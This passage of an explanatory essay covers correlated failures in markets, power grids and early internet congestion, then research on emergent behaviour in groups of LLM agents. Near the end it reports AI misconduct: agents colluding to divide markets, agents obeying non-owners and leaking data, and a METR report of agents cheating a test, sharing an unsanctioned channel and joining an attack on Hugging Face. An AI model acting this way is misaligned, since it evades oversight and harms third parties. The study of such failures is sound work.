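In certain shares, the only remaining offers were *stub quotes*, prices so far from the market that nobody expects to trade at them. Firms post them only to meet a formal duty to quote. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. More than 98 per cent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10 per cent of their earlier price, but over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were at least 60 per cent away from it, and the exchanges later cancelled those trades. Each firm had good reason to install the safety device that led it to withdraw. The CFTC and SEC staff concluded that one firm's withdrawal may make little difference to the whole market, but many withdrawals at once can cause a crisis.

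Deciding when a halt should start is also difficult. The US had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, but prices never fell far enough that day to trigger them. Afterwards the SEC introduced a five-minute pause for any large company's shares that moved 10 per cent within five minutes. This would have caught the wildest trades, but a fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell only about 6 per cent in the worst four and a half minutes, below that limit. A lower limit would stop more crashes, but also more price changes with good reasons behind them. And if traders can see that a halt is close, they have a reason to sell before it begins.

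Cancelling bad trades can also put firms at risk. If a firm buys a share and immediately sells it, the exchange might cancel only one of the two trades, leaving the firm with a position it never wanted. Several firms told the investigators that they had worried about this while deciding whether to keep trading. The SEC's staff planned to consider an alternative that bans trades outside a set price range and lets trading continue within it.

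### August 2007: similar portfolios sold together

The flash crash lasted minutes, but a similar loop can take days. In the second week of August 2007, several of the most successful hedge funds in the United States suffered record losses. These funds used computer models to choose some shares to buy and others to bet against, in equal amounts, so that the effects of a general rise or fall in the market would cancel out.

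The funds kept their portfolios secret, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it bought the shares that had done worst the day before and bet against those that had done best.

| August 2007 | Simulated strategy | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −2.95% |
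| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +0.04% |

The strategy lost money on Tuesday and Wednesday while the overall market rose. Real funds had invested borrowed money, which made their losses larger. Press reports put those losses at between 5 and 30 per cent for the month so far.

Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund had to sell its portfolio quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. Other funds used similar methods and owned many of the same shares. The sale lowered the prices of shares these funds owned and raised the prices of shares they had bet against. To limit their losses, they reduced their own positions, which moved prices further in the same direction. Friday's rebound supports this explanation, because prices that fell only because of forced sales should recover once the selling ends. If the models had simply stopped working, there would be no reason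 for such a sharp recovery.

This loop has a critical number, like the one for a bridge. Suppose each fund responds to a 1 per cent loss in the shared portfolio by selling enough to cause a further loss of *a* per cent. With *N* funds, an initial loss grows to 1/(1 − *Na*) times its original size. If *a* is 0.05, a figure invented for this example, 10 funds double the loss and 18 funds make it ten times as large. At 20 funds the calculated loss grows without limit, and the losses stop only when new buyers arrive or the funds have nothing left to sell.

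The simulated strategy showed no clear sign of trouble in August 1998, even though Long-Term Capital Management, a very large hedge fund, was losing heavily after Russia defaulted on its debt. Khandani and Lo think that in 1998 fewer firms combined this kind of share trading with the investments that were failing, the strategy attracted less money, and funds borrowed less. As competition grew, the strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38 per cent in 1995 to 0.13 per cent in 2007. A fund that wanted to keep up its profits had to borrow more, which made it more likely to sell after a loss.

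In a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) examined records of individual trades and concluded that the selling had started gradually in July and that firms which normally stood ready to buy had begun to withdraw on 8 August. They stress that all their evidence is indirect. In 2007 they had written that some of the people directly involved already knew what had happened, but a year later they thought these people may not have been fully aware of the wider situation. That would make sense if each firm could see only its own portfolio.

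### Knight Capital: one faulty program

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had a different kind of accident on 1 August 2012. In late July its staff had incorrectly installed new software on the system that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. According to the SEC, the new software triggered a defective function that Knight had left in the system, so the system could no longer recognise when an order had been filled and kept sending more.

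Knight was trying to fill 212 small customer orders. According to the SEC's order against the firm, its system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes, or about 19,000 for each customer order. The SEC also found that Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in another 74. It lost more than $460 million. The law firm WilmerHale notes that Knight's system had sent staff 97 automated emails identifying an error.

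An engineer could have found the fault by testing this program alone: sending it one order, filling that order, and checking whether it stopped. Turning off the faulty system would also have ended the problem. Neither step would have worked as well in 2010. The fast traders' programs would have passed such a test, and if one of the 16 accounts had stopped trading, the other 15 could have kept passing contracts to one another.

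### What changes if the traders are AI models

Good results in calm markets don't show how trading programs will behave in a crisis. SEC staff (2020) found that algorithmic trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types may worsen periods of unusual stress. The events of 2007 and 2010 are evidence of that danger, although they happened before firms had AI models that could carry out complex tasks.

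Such models might increase the risk of correlated failure. The hedge funds of 2007 resembled one another because their managers had separately arrived at similar methods, but firms using the same AI model would share a source of decisions.

Banks normally limit risk by lending to many borrowers, since one borrower's failure has little to do with another's. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) show mathematically that the risk of a fault in a shared model can't be spread in this way. The fault affects many agents together, so the average loss in the worst cases stays above a fixed minimum however many agents use the model.

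Agents can also influence one another. If each agent is more likely to act when others do, they cause more harm together than the sum of what they would cause separately, much as each fund's selling in 2007 led to more selling. If agents follow one another more closely under stress, they can fail together even without a shared fault. The firms that withdrew from the stock market in 2010 at least show that separate traders can all make the same decision within minutes.

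The numbers in this preliminary theoretical paper are illustrations, not measurements. Its argument about shared faults is sound but limited. The size of the risk in practice depends on how similarly agents behave when they share a model but have different instructions and information, and Nagaraj and Lee leave measuring that similarity to future work.

Their conclusion about circuit breakers is more open to challenge. They argue that no amount of monitoring or intervention while the agents are running can lower the risk of an irreversible disaster, so regulators should limit dependence on any single model beforehand. But this conclusion depends on their starting assumption that a review can't catch the irreversible action in time. Much of the damage in the flash crash was reversible. Prices recovered within about half an hour, the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, and a five-second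 halt helped a great deal.

The losses of August 2007 were harder to undo. Many funds had reduced their positions by Thursday night and so missed part of Friday's recovery. A halt on Friday would have come too late for them. Less similar portfolios would have protected them earlier in the week, but no fund could easily have known how closely its portfolio resembled the others'.

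## Where have power grids and computer networks failed in the same way?

The hedge funds of August 2007 held similar portfolios without knowing it. In Germany, hundreds of thousands of solar installations behaved alike because a published rule required them to. Data centres in Virginia and computers on the early internet also followed rules that made sense for each one separately.

### German solar panels and 50.2 hertz

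Europe's electricity grid runs at 50 cycles a second (50 Hz). The generators in power stations speed up slightly when they supply more power than customers are using and slow down when they supply less, and the grid's frequency rises and falls with them. Any device connected to the grid can therefore detect a surplus or shortage by measuring the frequency. A solar installation does this through its *inverter*, which converts the panels' current into the form the grid uses.

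Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys, traces the problem to requirements introduced in 2005 and 2006. Generators on the low-voltage network, including solar panels, had to switch off immediately if the frequency rose to 50.2 Hz. This is sensible for a single rooftop system, because a high frequency means the grid has surplus power, and switching the system off reduces that surplus very slightly. Solar power was also negligible at the time.

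Subsidies then made solar capacity grow very quickly. *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry (BMWi), compares the capacity at stake to that of 9 to 13 large power plants. At 1 gigawatt (GW) per plant, that is 9 to 13 GW, while the reserve in the connected European grid could cover only 3 GW. If each roof supplies 5 kilowatts, losing the output of 600,000 roofs would use up that reserve. Only panels producing power count, so the same roofs could threaten the grid at noon but not at night.

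If a fault elsewhere pushed the frequency up to 50.2 Hz on a sunny day, every inverter would be right to reduce its output. But they would all disconnect completely at once, turning the surplus into a shortage of several gigawatts. If they all reconnected at once when the frequency recovered, the surplus could return. Such high frequencies are rare, but in November 2006 a failure split the European grid into three parts, and the frequency in the north-eastern part rose above 51 Hz.

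The government made the response gradual. An ordinance that took effect in July 2012 required owners and network operators to convert about 315,000 older installations within three years. According to the trade publication pv Europe, these now switch off at different frequencies, while newer inverters gradually reduce their output as the frequency rises. If 10 GW of panels cut their output by 40 per cent for each hertz above 50.2 Hz, they remove 0.4 GW at 50.3 Hz, whereas under the old rule all 10 GW would already have switched off. They remove more only if the frequency keeps rising.

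*Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), by the German network technology forum FNN, estimated that converting the solar systems would cost €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €560 for each of the 315,000 installations. The work ran late because it involved so many network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers, and about 200,000 installations had been converted by August 2014, according to pv magazine (2014).

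According to *System Stability Regulation*, a page from the German grid operators, inverter models missing from their official list are exempt from conversion, although pv Europe states that all older systems above 10 kilowatts have been converted. The ordinance also left out systems of 10 kilowatts or less. That exemption is safe as long as the exempt systems together stay well within the reserve. Their number can't grow because new installations of every size must follow the gradual rule.

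Network operators and the people who wrote the rule could have predicted this danger with simple arithmetic, using the switch-off frequency in the rule, the installed solar capacity, and the size of the European reserve. Testing inverters one at a time could not reveal it, because each inverter passed by switching off at 50.2 Hz. *The German 50.2 Hz problem*, by DNV, a consultancy that tests energy equipment, therefore recommends testing the whole system as well as its components.

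### Data centres that left the grid together

Computers can't tolerate even a brief loss of voltage, so data centres have batteries or flywheels that take over almost instantly, and diesel generators for longer interruptions. NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, describes in its *Incident Review* what happened when many data centres switched to this equipment at the same moment.

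At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a high-voltage line in an area of Virginia with many data centres. Faults on power lines are often temporary, so the line's controls automatically tried to reconnect it several times from each end. This fault was permanent, so every attempt caused another short circuit. The voltage dipped six times within 82 seconds, for less than a tenth of a second each time. The line's protection worked correctly every time.

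Many of the data centres had a second layer of protection that counted the dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, a site switches to backup power and stays on it until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and the grid immediately lost about 1,260 megawatts (MW) of demand, which did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all from data centres, and the grid's own equipment disconnected none of it.

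Both sets of controls did what their owners intended. Trying a line again restores power quickly after a passing fault, and switching to backup protects computers from a supply that keeps failing. A single 50 MW site could disconnect with little noticeable effect on the grid, but 1,500 MW is equivalent to 30 such sites. The sudden drop in demand raised the grid's frequency and voltage. Operators brought the voltage back to normal, and NERC judged that neither frequency nor voltage had reached a dangerous level.

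In that event the sites mostly reacted alike to one signal, without needing to influence one another. A larger event on 22 July 2026 also involved feedback through the grid. PJM, the company that runs the grid in Virginia and much of the surrounding region, reports that a mechanical failure took a line out of service and data centres drawing 2,970 MW left the grid. The voltage rose because less power was flowing, and data centres drawing another 1,099 MW then left in response.

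The second wave was 37 per cent as large as the first. If each later wave shrank by the same ratio, the total would come to about 1.6 times the first wave and the process would die out. If each wave were as large as the last, the process would continue until the remaining data centres could tolerate the voltage or none were left. We can't tell from one event how this ratio will change as companies build more data centres. The figures are also preliminary. Demand across PJM's region fell by about 3,800 MW, less than the two waves combined, perhaps because some sites had already returned.

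Before 2024, no single company had all the information needed to predict such an event. Each data-centre owner could look up when its own site would switch to backup power, and grid operators knew how their lines would try to reconnect. Owners had little reason to investigate, because a successful switch to backup looked like good protection. A commentary in POWER Magazine points out that the resulting trouble on the grid doesn't appear as a problem in a data centre's own event log.

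The operators had a precedent. According to PJM, many wind and solar inverters had also disconnected during minor disturbances, which led to voluntary guidelines in 2019. After January 2025, the operators also had a review in which NERC advised them to study how much demand a fault could remove. Virginia again lost about 1,500 MW of demand on 17 February 2025. Yet when NERC later surveyed grid companies, it found that they generally lacked adequate procedures for data centres.

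NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (May 2026) lists the data to collect on each site, including the voltages and delays at which it disconnects and reconnects, the settings of its backup equipment, and recordings of how it behaves during real faults. The alert also recommends testing new sites, where possible, by raising and lowering the voltage by at least 10 per cent. A 10 per cent test would probably have missed the danger in 2024, when the voltage fell by 60 to 75 per cent several times in quick succession. A test at one site also can't show how many others would disconnect at the same time. NERC's separate advice to simulate the combined loss from many sites is more useful for that.

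Following the alert was voluntary. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, FERC, the federal energy regulator, ordered NERC to submit binding standards by the end of the year (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). By mid-October, the proposed standards covered sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC and PJM each sent proposals to the regulator in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

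This first set of national standards will not include minimum requirements for *ride-through*, the ability to stay connected during a short disturbance. PJM expects those in 2027. It also has its own proposal to keep large sites in its region connected during disturbances (PJM, 2026). Texas already has a ride-through standard, and the first sites built to it are about to open, according to *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026). Cooper, who runs the energy company ON.energy, argues in the article for firm rules of this kind.

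Because the proposed national standards have a size limit, they would not cover thirty sites of 49 MW each, although together these sites would draw nearly as much power as the load that disconnected from the grid in 2024. Whether that matters depends on how many sites are just under the limit and whether their settings match.

### The internet's congestion collapse

The internet carries data in small packets. A computer on the network, called a *host*, keeps a copy of each packet it sends until the receiver acknowledges it, and resends the packet if no acknowledgement arrives in time. *Routers*, which pass packets along, hold them in a queue when they arrive faster than the next link can carry them, and discard packets when the queue is full.

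Resending late packets makes a single host more reliable, but a packet may be late only because it is waiting in a queue. In an example with invented figures, a link carries 100 packets a second, and each host keeps 10 packets under way and resends any packet not acknowledged within one second. With 9 hosts, a packet waits at most 0.9 seconds, but with 11 it can wait 1.1 seconds, and hosts start resending packets that are still in the queue. The copies lengthen the queue, which makes more packets late and produces more copies. During this *congestion collapse*, the link stays fully busy but spends much of its capacity carrying duplicates. The critical number in this example is 10 hosts.

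In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, some 400 yards away, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. A page of 2,000 characters that had taken half a second to send would now have taken nearly seven minutes. Van Jacobson, a researcher at the laboratory, described the event in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988).

Jacobson's remedy changed the software in the hosts but not in the routers. Each host now estimated how much delays normally varied, which made it less likely to mistake a slow packet for a lost one, and it waited longer after each failed attempt. It also began each transfer with very few packets and built up from there. Most importantly, it treated a lost packet as a sign of congestion and halved the number of packets it allowed in the network at once. While packets were getting through, it raised that number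 by about one per round trip. Loss was a usable sign of congestion because damage in transit destroyed far fewer than 1 per cent of packets on most routes.

He tested the change on four pairs of machines that shared one link. The router's queue could hold 50 packets, and each pair could have up to 32 in transit. One pair could not fill the queue, but any two could overflow it, so testing the old software on a single pair would not have revealed the problem. About 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent with the old software were repeats, compared with 89 of 8,281 with the new rule.

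Jacobson's rule needs no central controller because the congested link provides the signal. When the link's queue overflows, the hosts using it lose packets and slow down, without needing to know how many other hosts there are. With the older software, each host responded to congestion by sending more, much as walkers on a swaying bridge make it sway more. Jacobson's rule lets hosts keep sending at a lower rate, whereas a market circuit breaker halts trading.

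The same rule also shares the link more evenly. For example, two hosts might share a link with room for 40 packets, one with 30 in transit and the other with 10. After a loss, they halve to 15 and 5. Each then adds one packet per round trip until they reach 25 and 15 and fill the link again. They halve to 12.5 and 7.5, then climb to 22.5 and 17.5. In two rounds, the gap between them has shrunk from 20 packets to 5, although neither host has any information about the other. This assumes that both lose packets at the same time and have equal round-trip times. On real networks, a host with a longer round trip speeds up more slowly and tends to get a smaller share.

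The remedy depends on most hosts following it, since a host that ignores losses can take capacity from those that slow down. It also makes hosts react to losses in the same way, so many can halve their sending rates at once, leave the link partly idle, and then fill it again together. In 1993 Sally Floyd and Jacobson proposed that routers discard a few packets at random before the queue is full, so that hosts slow down at different times. Germany similarly staggered the response of older solar panels by giving them different switch-off frequencies.

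John Nagle, an engineer who worked on a heavily loaded private network at Ford Aerospace, predicted the collapse in January 1984 in *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks*. He reasoned that once delays grew longer than the hosts' longest resending interval, the hosts would fill the network with duplicate packets, and the network would stay in that state. Operators could have watched for the danger by measuring round-trip times, queue lengths and the share of packets that were duplicates. Nagle noted that the ARPANET, the main research network of the time, normally avoided the problem because it had plenty of spare capacity.

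## What has been observed when AI agents act in groups?

Nagle could work out on paper how a crowded network would fail because every host followed a rule that engineers had written. Nobody writes such a rule for a *large language model* (LLM), an AI system that produces text in response to text, so researchers have to run LLM agents together to find out how groups of them behave. Many of these experiments show groups doing things that single agents don't do. Fewer experiments vary the number of agents, and only those can reveal a critical number.

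### A preference that appears on the third move

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) put 24 copies of one model into a game without a leader. The simulation repeatedly picks two agents at random. Each names a letter from a list of ten, and both gain 100 points if the letters match or lose 50 if they differ. An agent sees the results of its own last five turns but isn't told that it belongs to a group.

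The researchers tested three versions of Meta's Llama model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In every case the whole group came to use a single letter, and groups of 200 did so too. Some letters won much more often than others, even with models that showed no preference among the ten letters on their first turn.

To find out why, the team reduced the list to two letters, Q and M. In 10,000 first turns, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, showing no clear preference. Its second choices were also balanced, but on the third turn it began to favour M. An agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q, failing both times, chose M 55 per cent of the time. After the reverse history, M against Q and then Q against M, an unbiased agent should choose Q 55 per cent of the time, but the real agent chose M 85 per cent of the time. Each extra M enters another agent's memory and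 makes that agent more likely to choose M, so a slight preference grows until the whole group shares it.

The agents were unbiased when tested alone with an empty memory, but as a group they were biased. The team traced the cause by giving one agent different histories and recording its choices. This method works with a single agent, but only if the tester already suspects what to look for.

A group that had settled on one letter could also switch to the other. The researchers added agents that always used the other letter and measured how many it took to convert the rest. The share needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent of the group, depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted.

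Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents develop conventions spontaneously. They point out that the game's code makes agents keep only the matching letter once they have matched, which favours agreement from the start. The models might also know the game from their training data and reproduce its usual result. When Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, most recognised it as a coordination game and answered that the best strategy after a success is to repeat the same choice.

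In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the original team reports that every model it questioned thought the game had two players. If each pair had stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would not have agreed on one.

Barrie and Törnberg's objection fairly challenges the claim that the agents' agreement was spontaneous, but it hardly weakens the evidence of bias. Knowing the game might explain why the agents agree, but not why they agree on M more often than Q. And if agents together produce a harmful result, it makes little practical difference whether they learned the behavior from published experiments.

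### Larger groups make the outcome more certain

In a follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) varied the number of agents, replaced the letters with eleven pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive, and used four models. In groups of 24, playing the game sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created one where there had been none. When choosing between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents favoured "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents favoured "his", although the four models had almost the same preferences individually.

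GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" more often in larger groups. They did so in 63 per cent of runs at the smallest of four group sizes, and in 72, 98 and 100 per cent at the next three sizes.

The rule about random pushes explains most of this. Suppose each agent independently picks a certain word 52 per cent of the time. That word will have a majority in about 58 per cent of groups of 25, because luck often outweighs such a small preference. In groups of 2,500, it will have a majority about 98 per cent of the time, because the effect of the preference grows in proportion to the number of agents, N, while the effect of luck grows only in proportion to √N. In the game, agents also adapt to one another, which turns a majority into unanimity.

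The group size at which the result became certain varied widely. Two Llama agents were enough when the choice was between "short" and "tall", while Qwen agents choosing between "Black" and "White" could still go either way in groups approaching 10,000. A trial with few agents can also predict the wrong result. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", and the reversal towards "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more.

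None of these choices is harmful, whether one agent makes it or a thousand do. The experiment shows that a group can acquire a bias its members lack, and that group size matters. It doesn't show how serious the effect would be in a task such as screening job applicants. Every group consisted of copies of one model, which makes shared leanings as strong as possible.

According to *Indirect tipping* (2026), the minority of agents needed to overturn a convention can rise or fall as the group grows, depending on the model and the competing conventions, before it levels off. Beyond that point, a trial with a moderately large group can stand in for a trial with a huge one.

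### Predicting a group from one agent

Flint and colleagues simulated groups of 10,000 language models instead of running them all at once. They recorded how likely a single model was to choose each word after every possible history, and based the simulations on those records. The results closely matched smaller experiments with real models. In this game, sufficiently thorough testing of one agent predicted what the group would do.

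It worked because the game is tiny. With two words and a memory of five turns, there are only 1,365 possible histories, including the shorter ones at the start of the game. Agents that exchange ordinary messages can receive far more texts than anyone could test.

A simplified description of how agents behave can be misleading. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) compares eight models with the classical theory of how groups reach agreement, in which each member moves towards an average of the others' opinions. In 73,080 controlled exchanges, none of the theory's three main assumptions held. Averaging still predicted single steps reasonably well, but not the group's final opinion. Small errors can accumulate over many steps. If each step is off by half a point in the same direction, the total error after 50 steps is 25 points.

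*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) raises the question of whether an agent responds to the number or the fraction of its contacts who have done something, which also matters for group size. If an agent passes on a post once three contacts have shared it, giving it more contacts makes the post spread more easily. If it instead waits for 30 per cent of its contacts, it needs three to share the post when it has ten contacts, but thirty when it has a hundred. Earlier models of how behaviour spreads had to assume one rule or the other, but researchers can measure which one an LLM agent follows.

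### Can a group be too large to agree?

For two of the word pairs, large groups of Llama agents became less likely to agree at all. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, looked for the group size at which this happens. They gave half of the agents one arbitrary opinion, k, and the other half another, z. One agent at a time then saw a list of everyone else's opinions and chose which to support.

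Let m be the lead of opinion k, so that m is 0 when the group is evenly divided and 1 when everyone supports k. For almost every model, the probability that an agent chose k was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. When the lead is small, agents choosing in this way turn a lead of m into one of about βm. If β is 1.5, a lead of 10 per cent becomes about 15 per cent and keeps growing. If β is 0.8, it becomes 8 per cent and fades. β therefore acts like the gain from one car to the next, with the same dividing line at 1.

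Complete agreement requires a higher β. Even when everyone else supports k, an agent picks z with a probability of about e^(−2β). In a group of N agents, at least one usually dissents if N × e^(−2β) is more than 1. To avoid that, β must be above roughly ½ ln N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, β fell as the group grew, so at some size it dropped below the value needed for complete agreement. De Marzo and colleagues found that this critical size was larger for more capable models. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) repeated the measurement with six models, including newer ones, and found that some had no critical size.

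| Model | Critical size, De Marzo and colleagues | Critical size, Itkin |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (Itkin used Llama 3.3) | About 30 | About 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 | About 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 | About 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None found up to 1,000 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek, GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 | Not tested | None |

Itkin's figures are higher partly because he puts the limit where β falls to 1, a lower bar than complete agreement. He attributes the limit to some models' difficulty in spotting a narrow majority in a long list. Every model easily recognised a large majority at any group size. When Itkin added a count of the two opinions to GPT-4o's instructions, its β stopped falling and the critical size disappeared.

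De Marzo and colleagues had considered something similar and found no major difference in simple counting tasks as the lists got longer. Itkin's result is more direct evidence because he changed only what the agents could see, not the decision they faced. But it comes from a single-author preprint, and the extra sentence also made the instructions longer. If he is right, the critical size depends on both the model and how the shared medium presents the group, and someone could remove it by adding one line to a prompt.

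Agents stop acting together when their group exceeds this critical number, which is the opposite of what happens on a bridge. This limit would make a team of agents less useful. It could also protect against hazards that require many agents to do the same thing, though that protection may be weakening as models become more capable.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports measurements of Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500 agents. In larger groups, the agents' tendency to follow the majority stayed about as strong or grew slightly stronger, while their own preferences had less effect. The paper concludes that large groups are at least as likely as groups of 50 to end up collectively misaligned.

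An example with invented figures shows how conformity can hold a group to an opinion that its members would mostly reject on their own. Suppose each agent chooses opinion A with probability ½[tanh(2m − 0.2) + 1], where m is A's lead, the share of agents choosing A minus the share rejecting it. With no majority to follow, an agent chooses A only 40 per cent of the time. But if everyone starts out supporting A, the group settles at a lead of 0.93, with more than 96 per cent of its members still choosing A.

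Agents can also agree without influencing each other much. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed copies of a model on a square grid, where each saw only the yes-or-no answers of its four nearest neighbours. The agents aligned mainly because each already favoured one answer, and their neighbours had much less effect. De Nobili found no genuine phase transition, the abrupt change from disorder to order that physicists see in magnets.

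The words may explain part of the difference from De Marzo's results. De Marzo and colleagues used meaningless letters because they found that models strongly prefer "yes" to "no". In De Nobili's experiment, testing one agent would have revealed most of what the group would do.

### Tasks where groups do worse, and where they do better

Groups can also fail when every member is trying to cooperate. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a random number from 0 to 50. The group had up to 50 rounds of discussion to agree on one of these numbers, and no agent had any reason to prefer its own. Across 600 runs with two small Qwen models, the groups succeeded 42 per cent of the time. Success fell from 47 per cent with 4 agents to 33 per cent with 16.

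The decline was gradual, with no sign of a critical number between 4 and 16. When groups failed, they usually ran out of time and seldom settled on a wrong answer. Mentioning in the instructions that some agents might be malicious reduced the larger model's success rate from 75 to 59 per cent, even though every agent was honest. The larger model succeeded about four times as often as the smaller one, so these rates may not apply to the much stronger models now in use.

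Agreement was rarer still in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), where groups of 36 agents reached a consensus in 165 of 2,160 games, or 7.6 per cent. Changing the size of the group made little difference to which models and conditions succeeded, and what the agents could communicate mattered more. In one type of network, two models that could communicate with the whole group, one of them a very small model, matched or outperformed human players.

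Adding agents can also improve a group's work. *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models* (2023) reports that larger groups were less affected by hallucinations, the false statements language models sometimes produce, and that their decisions may have been more stable. Flint and colleagues cite earlier research in which two models gave more accurate and truthful answers when they debated each other. Comparing answers helps most when the agents' mistakes are independent.

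In groups that include people, the share of AI agents can matter more than their number. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes a game in which players tried to agree on how to describe things. When AI agents made up 12.5 per cent of the players, agreement was 8 per cent stronger than in all-human groups. At intermediate shares, agreement was weaker because the people and the agents tended towards different ways of speaking and neither side fully adapted. At 75 per cent, agreement was about as strong as at 12.5 per cent, but now the people were adopting the agents' language.

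A trial with only a few agents would therefore have suggested that adding more would help. Who adapted to whom is less certain than the change in agreement, because the analysis of movement at the lowest share included only three agents.

### Simulated roads and markets

The AI experiment most like the physical examples repeats Sugiyama's ring-road experiment with a language model controlling the cars. In *Sustained Heterogeneity*, Qi and Guan (2026) simulated the original track with its 22 cars and had GLM-4-Flash adjust each car's speed twice a second. The model received instructions much like those given to the human drivers, and a conventional safety program prevented collisions. Stop-and-go waves formed, as they had with the human drivers.

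The researchers then mixed cars driven by the language model with cars that followed a standard formula. With 22 cars on the ring, waves appeared once the model drove about 23 per cent of them, or roughly five cars. With fewer cars on the ring, the model had to drive a larger share before waves appeared. At the lowest density, equivalent to ten cars on the ring, no waves formed even when the model drove them all.

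Each car appeared safe by itself. In the 13,200 decisions of one run, the model's written reasoning consistently included the car's speed, the gap ahead and the movement of the car in front. But cars in similar situations kept making slightly different adjustments, and where the gaps were small, these differences led to hard braking. To check for simpler causes, Qi and Guan gave the formula-driven cars random disturbances, varied settings or a half-second delay. The speeds of the language-model cars still varied at least 5.8 times as much as those of the formula-driven cars in any of these tests.

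Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a critical number of individually benign AI agents, but it is a simulation with one fairly weak model and three runs per condition. The formula-driven cars tried to stay only 0.3 seconds behind the car ahead, much closer than most people drive, so the 23 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to real roads.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies agents with competing interests in a simulated market built at Microsoft with Arizona State University. Some agents shop for customers, while others sell for restaurants and building contractors. The best models came close to the ideal outcome for customers, but only when the search system showed them suitable businesses. Their performance fell sharply as the market grew.

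Every model also tended to accept the first offer it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as better quality. A tester could find this habit with one shopping agent and two offers, so it isn't purely a group effect. But its consequences for the market depend on how many customers use such agents, because sellers have little reason to put speed before quality until many buyers reward it. The fall in performance could also occur without any influence between agents, because each agent has more options to sort through.

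Agents in a market can also collude to keep prices high. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which LLM agents ran competing firms and decided how much to produce. Without being told to collude, the agents learned to divide the markets among themselves and did better than they would have by competing.

Dividing a market is profitable because it removes competition. Suppose the price in each of two towns is 100 minus the number of units on sale, and production costs nothing. If two firms compete in both towns, economic theory predicts they will together sell about 67 units in each town at a price of about 33. If each firm leaves one town to the other, the remaining seller in each town earns the most by selling 50 units at a price of 50, which is about 50% more than customers would pay under competition.

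Testing an agent alone can't reveal this behaviour, because the agent has no rival to divide anything with. The behaviour may be less likely in larger groups, because an understanding among ten firms is generally harder to maintain than one between two.

### Agents with real accounts

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a less controlled but more realistic study. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with LLM agents that had lasting memories, email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands on a computer. The researchers sometimes interacted with the agents normally and sometimes tried to make them fail.

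The failures in the eleven case studies included unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another, an example of agents influencing each other outside a simple game. But most of the other failures, such as obeying people who were not an agent's owner or revealing sensitive information, require only one agent, so these agents were not harmless individually. The case studies also can't show whether unsafe habits would spread faster among more agents.

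METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had shared an unsanctioned channel during a test in July, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. This is only a partial example of a hazard arising from a group of harmless agents, because many of the agents were already trying to cheat on the test. To find out how much the size of the group contributed, researchers would have to run the same agents alone and in smaller groups.

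## Why can an AI model pass its tests alone and still be hazardous in large numbers?

Developers mostly test a model by giving it tasks, one run at a time, and checking what it does. This can reveal that a model writes malware or deletes files without permission, but it can easily miss a hazard that depends on how many agents are running and what they share.

### Effects too small to notice in one agent

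An AI agent's tendencies can be as slight as one walker's effect on the damping of the Millennium Bridge. If each agent in a large group chooses one of two words 52 per cent of the time, that is enough to decide the outcome. A tester would need about 4,900 choices from one agent to have an 80 per cent chance of telling this preference from an even split, and would have to be testing the right pair of words.

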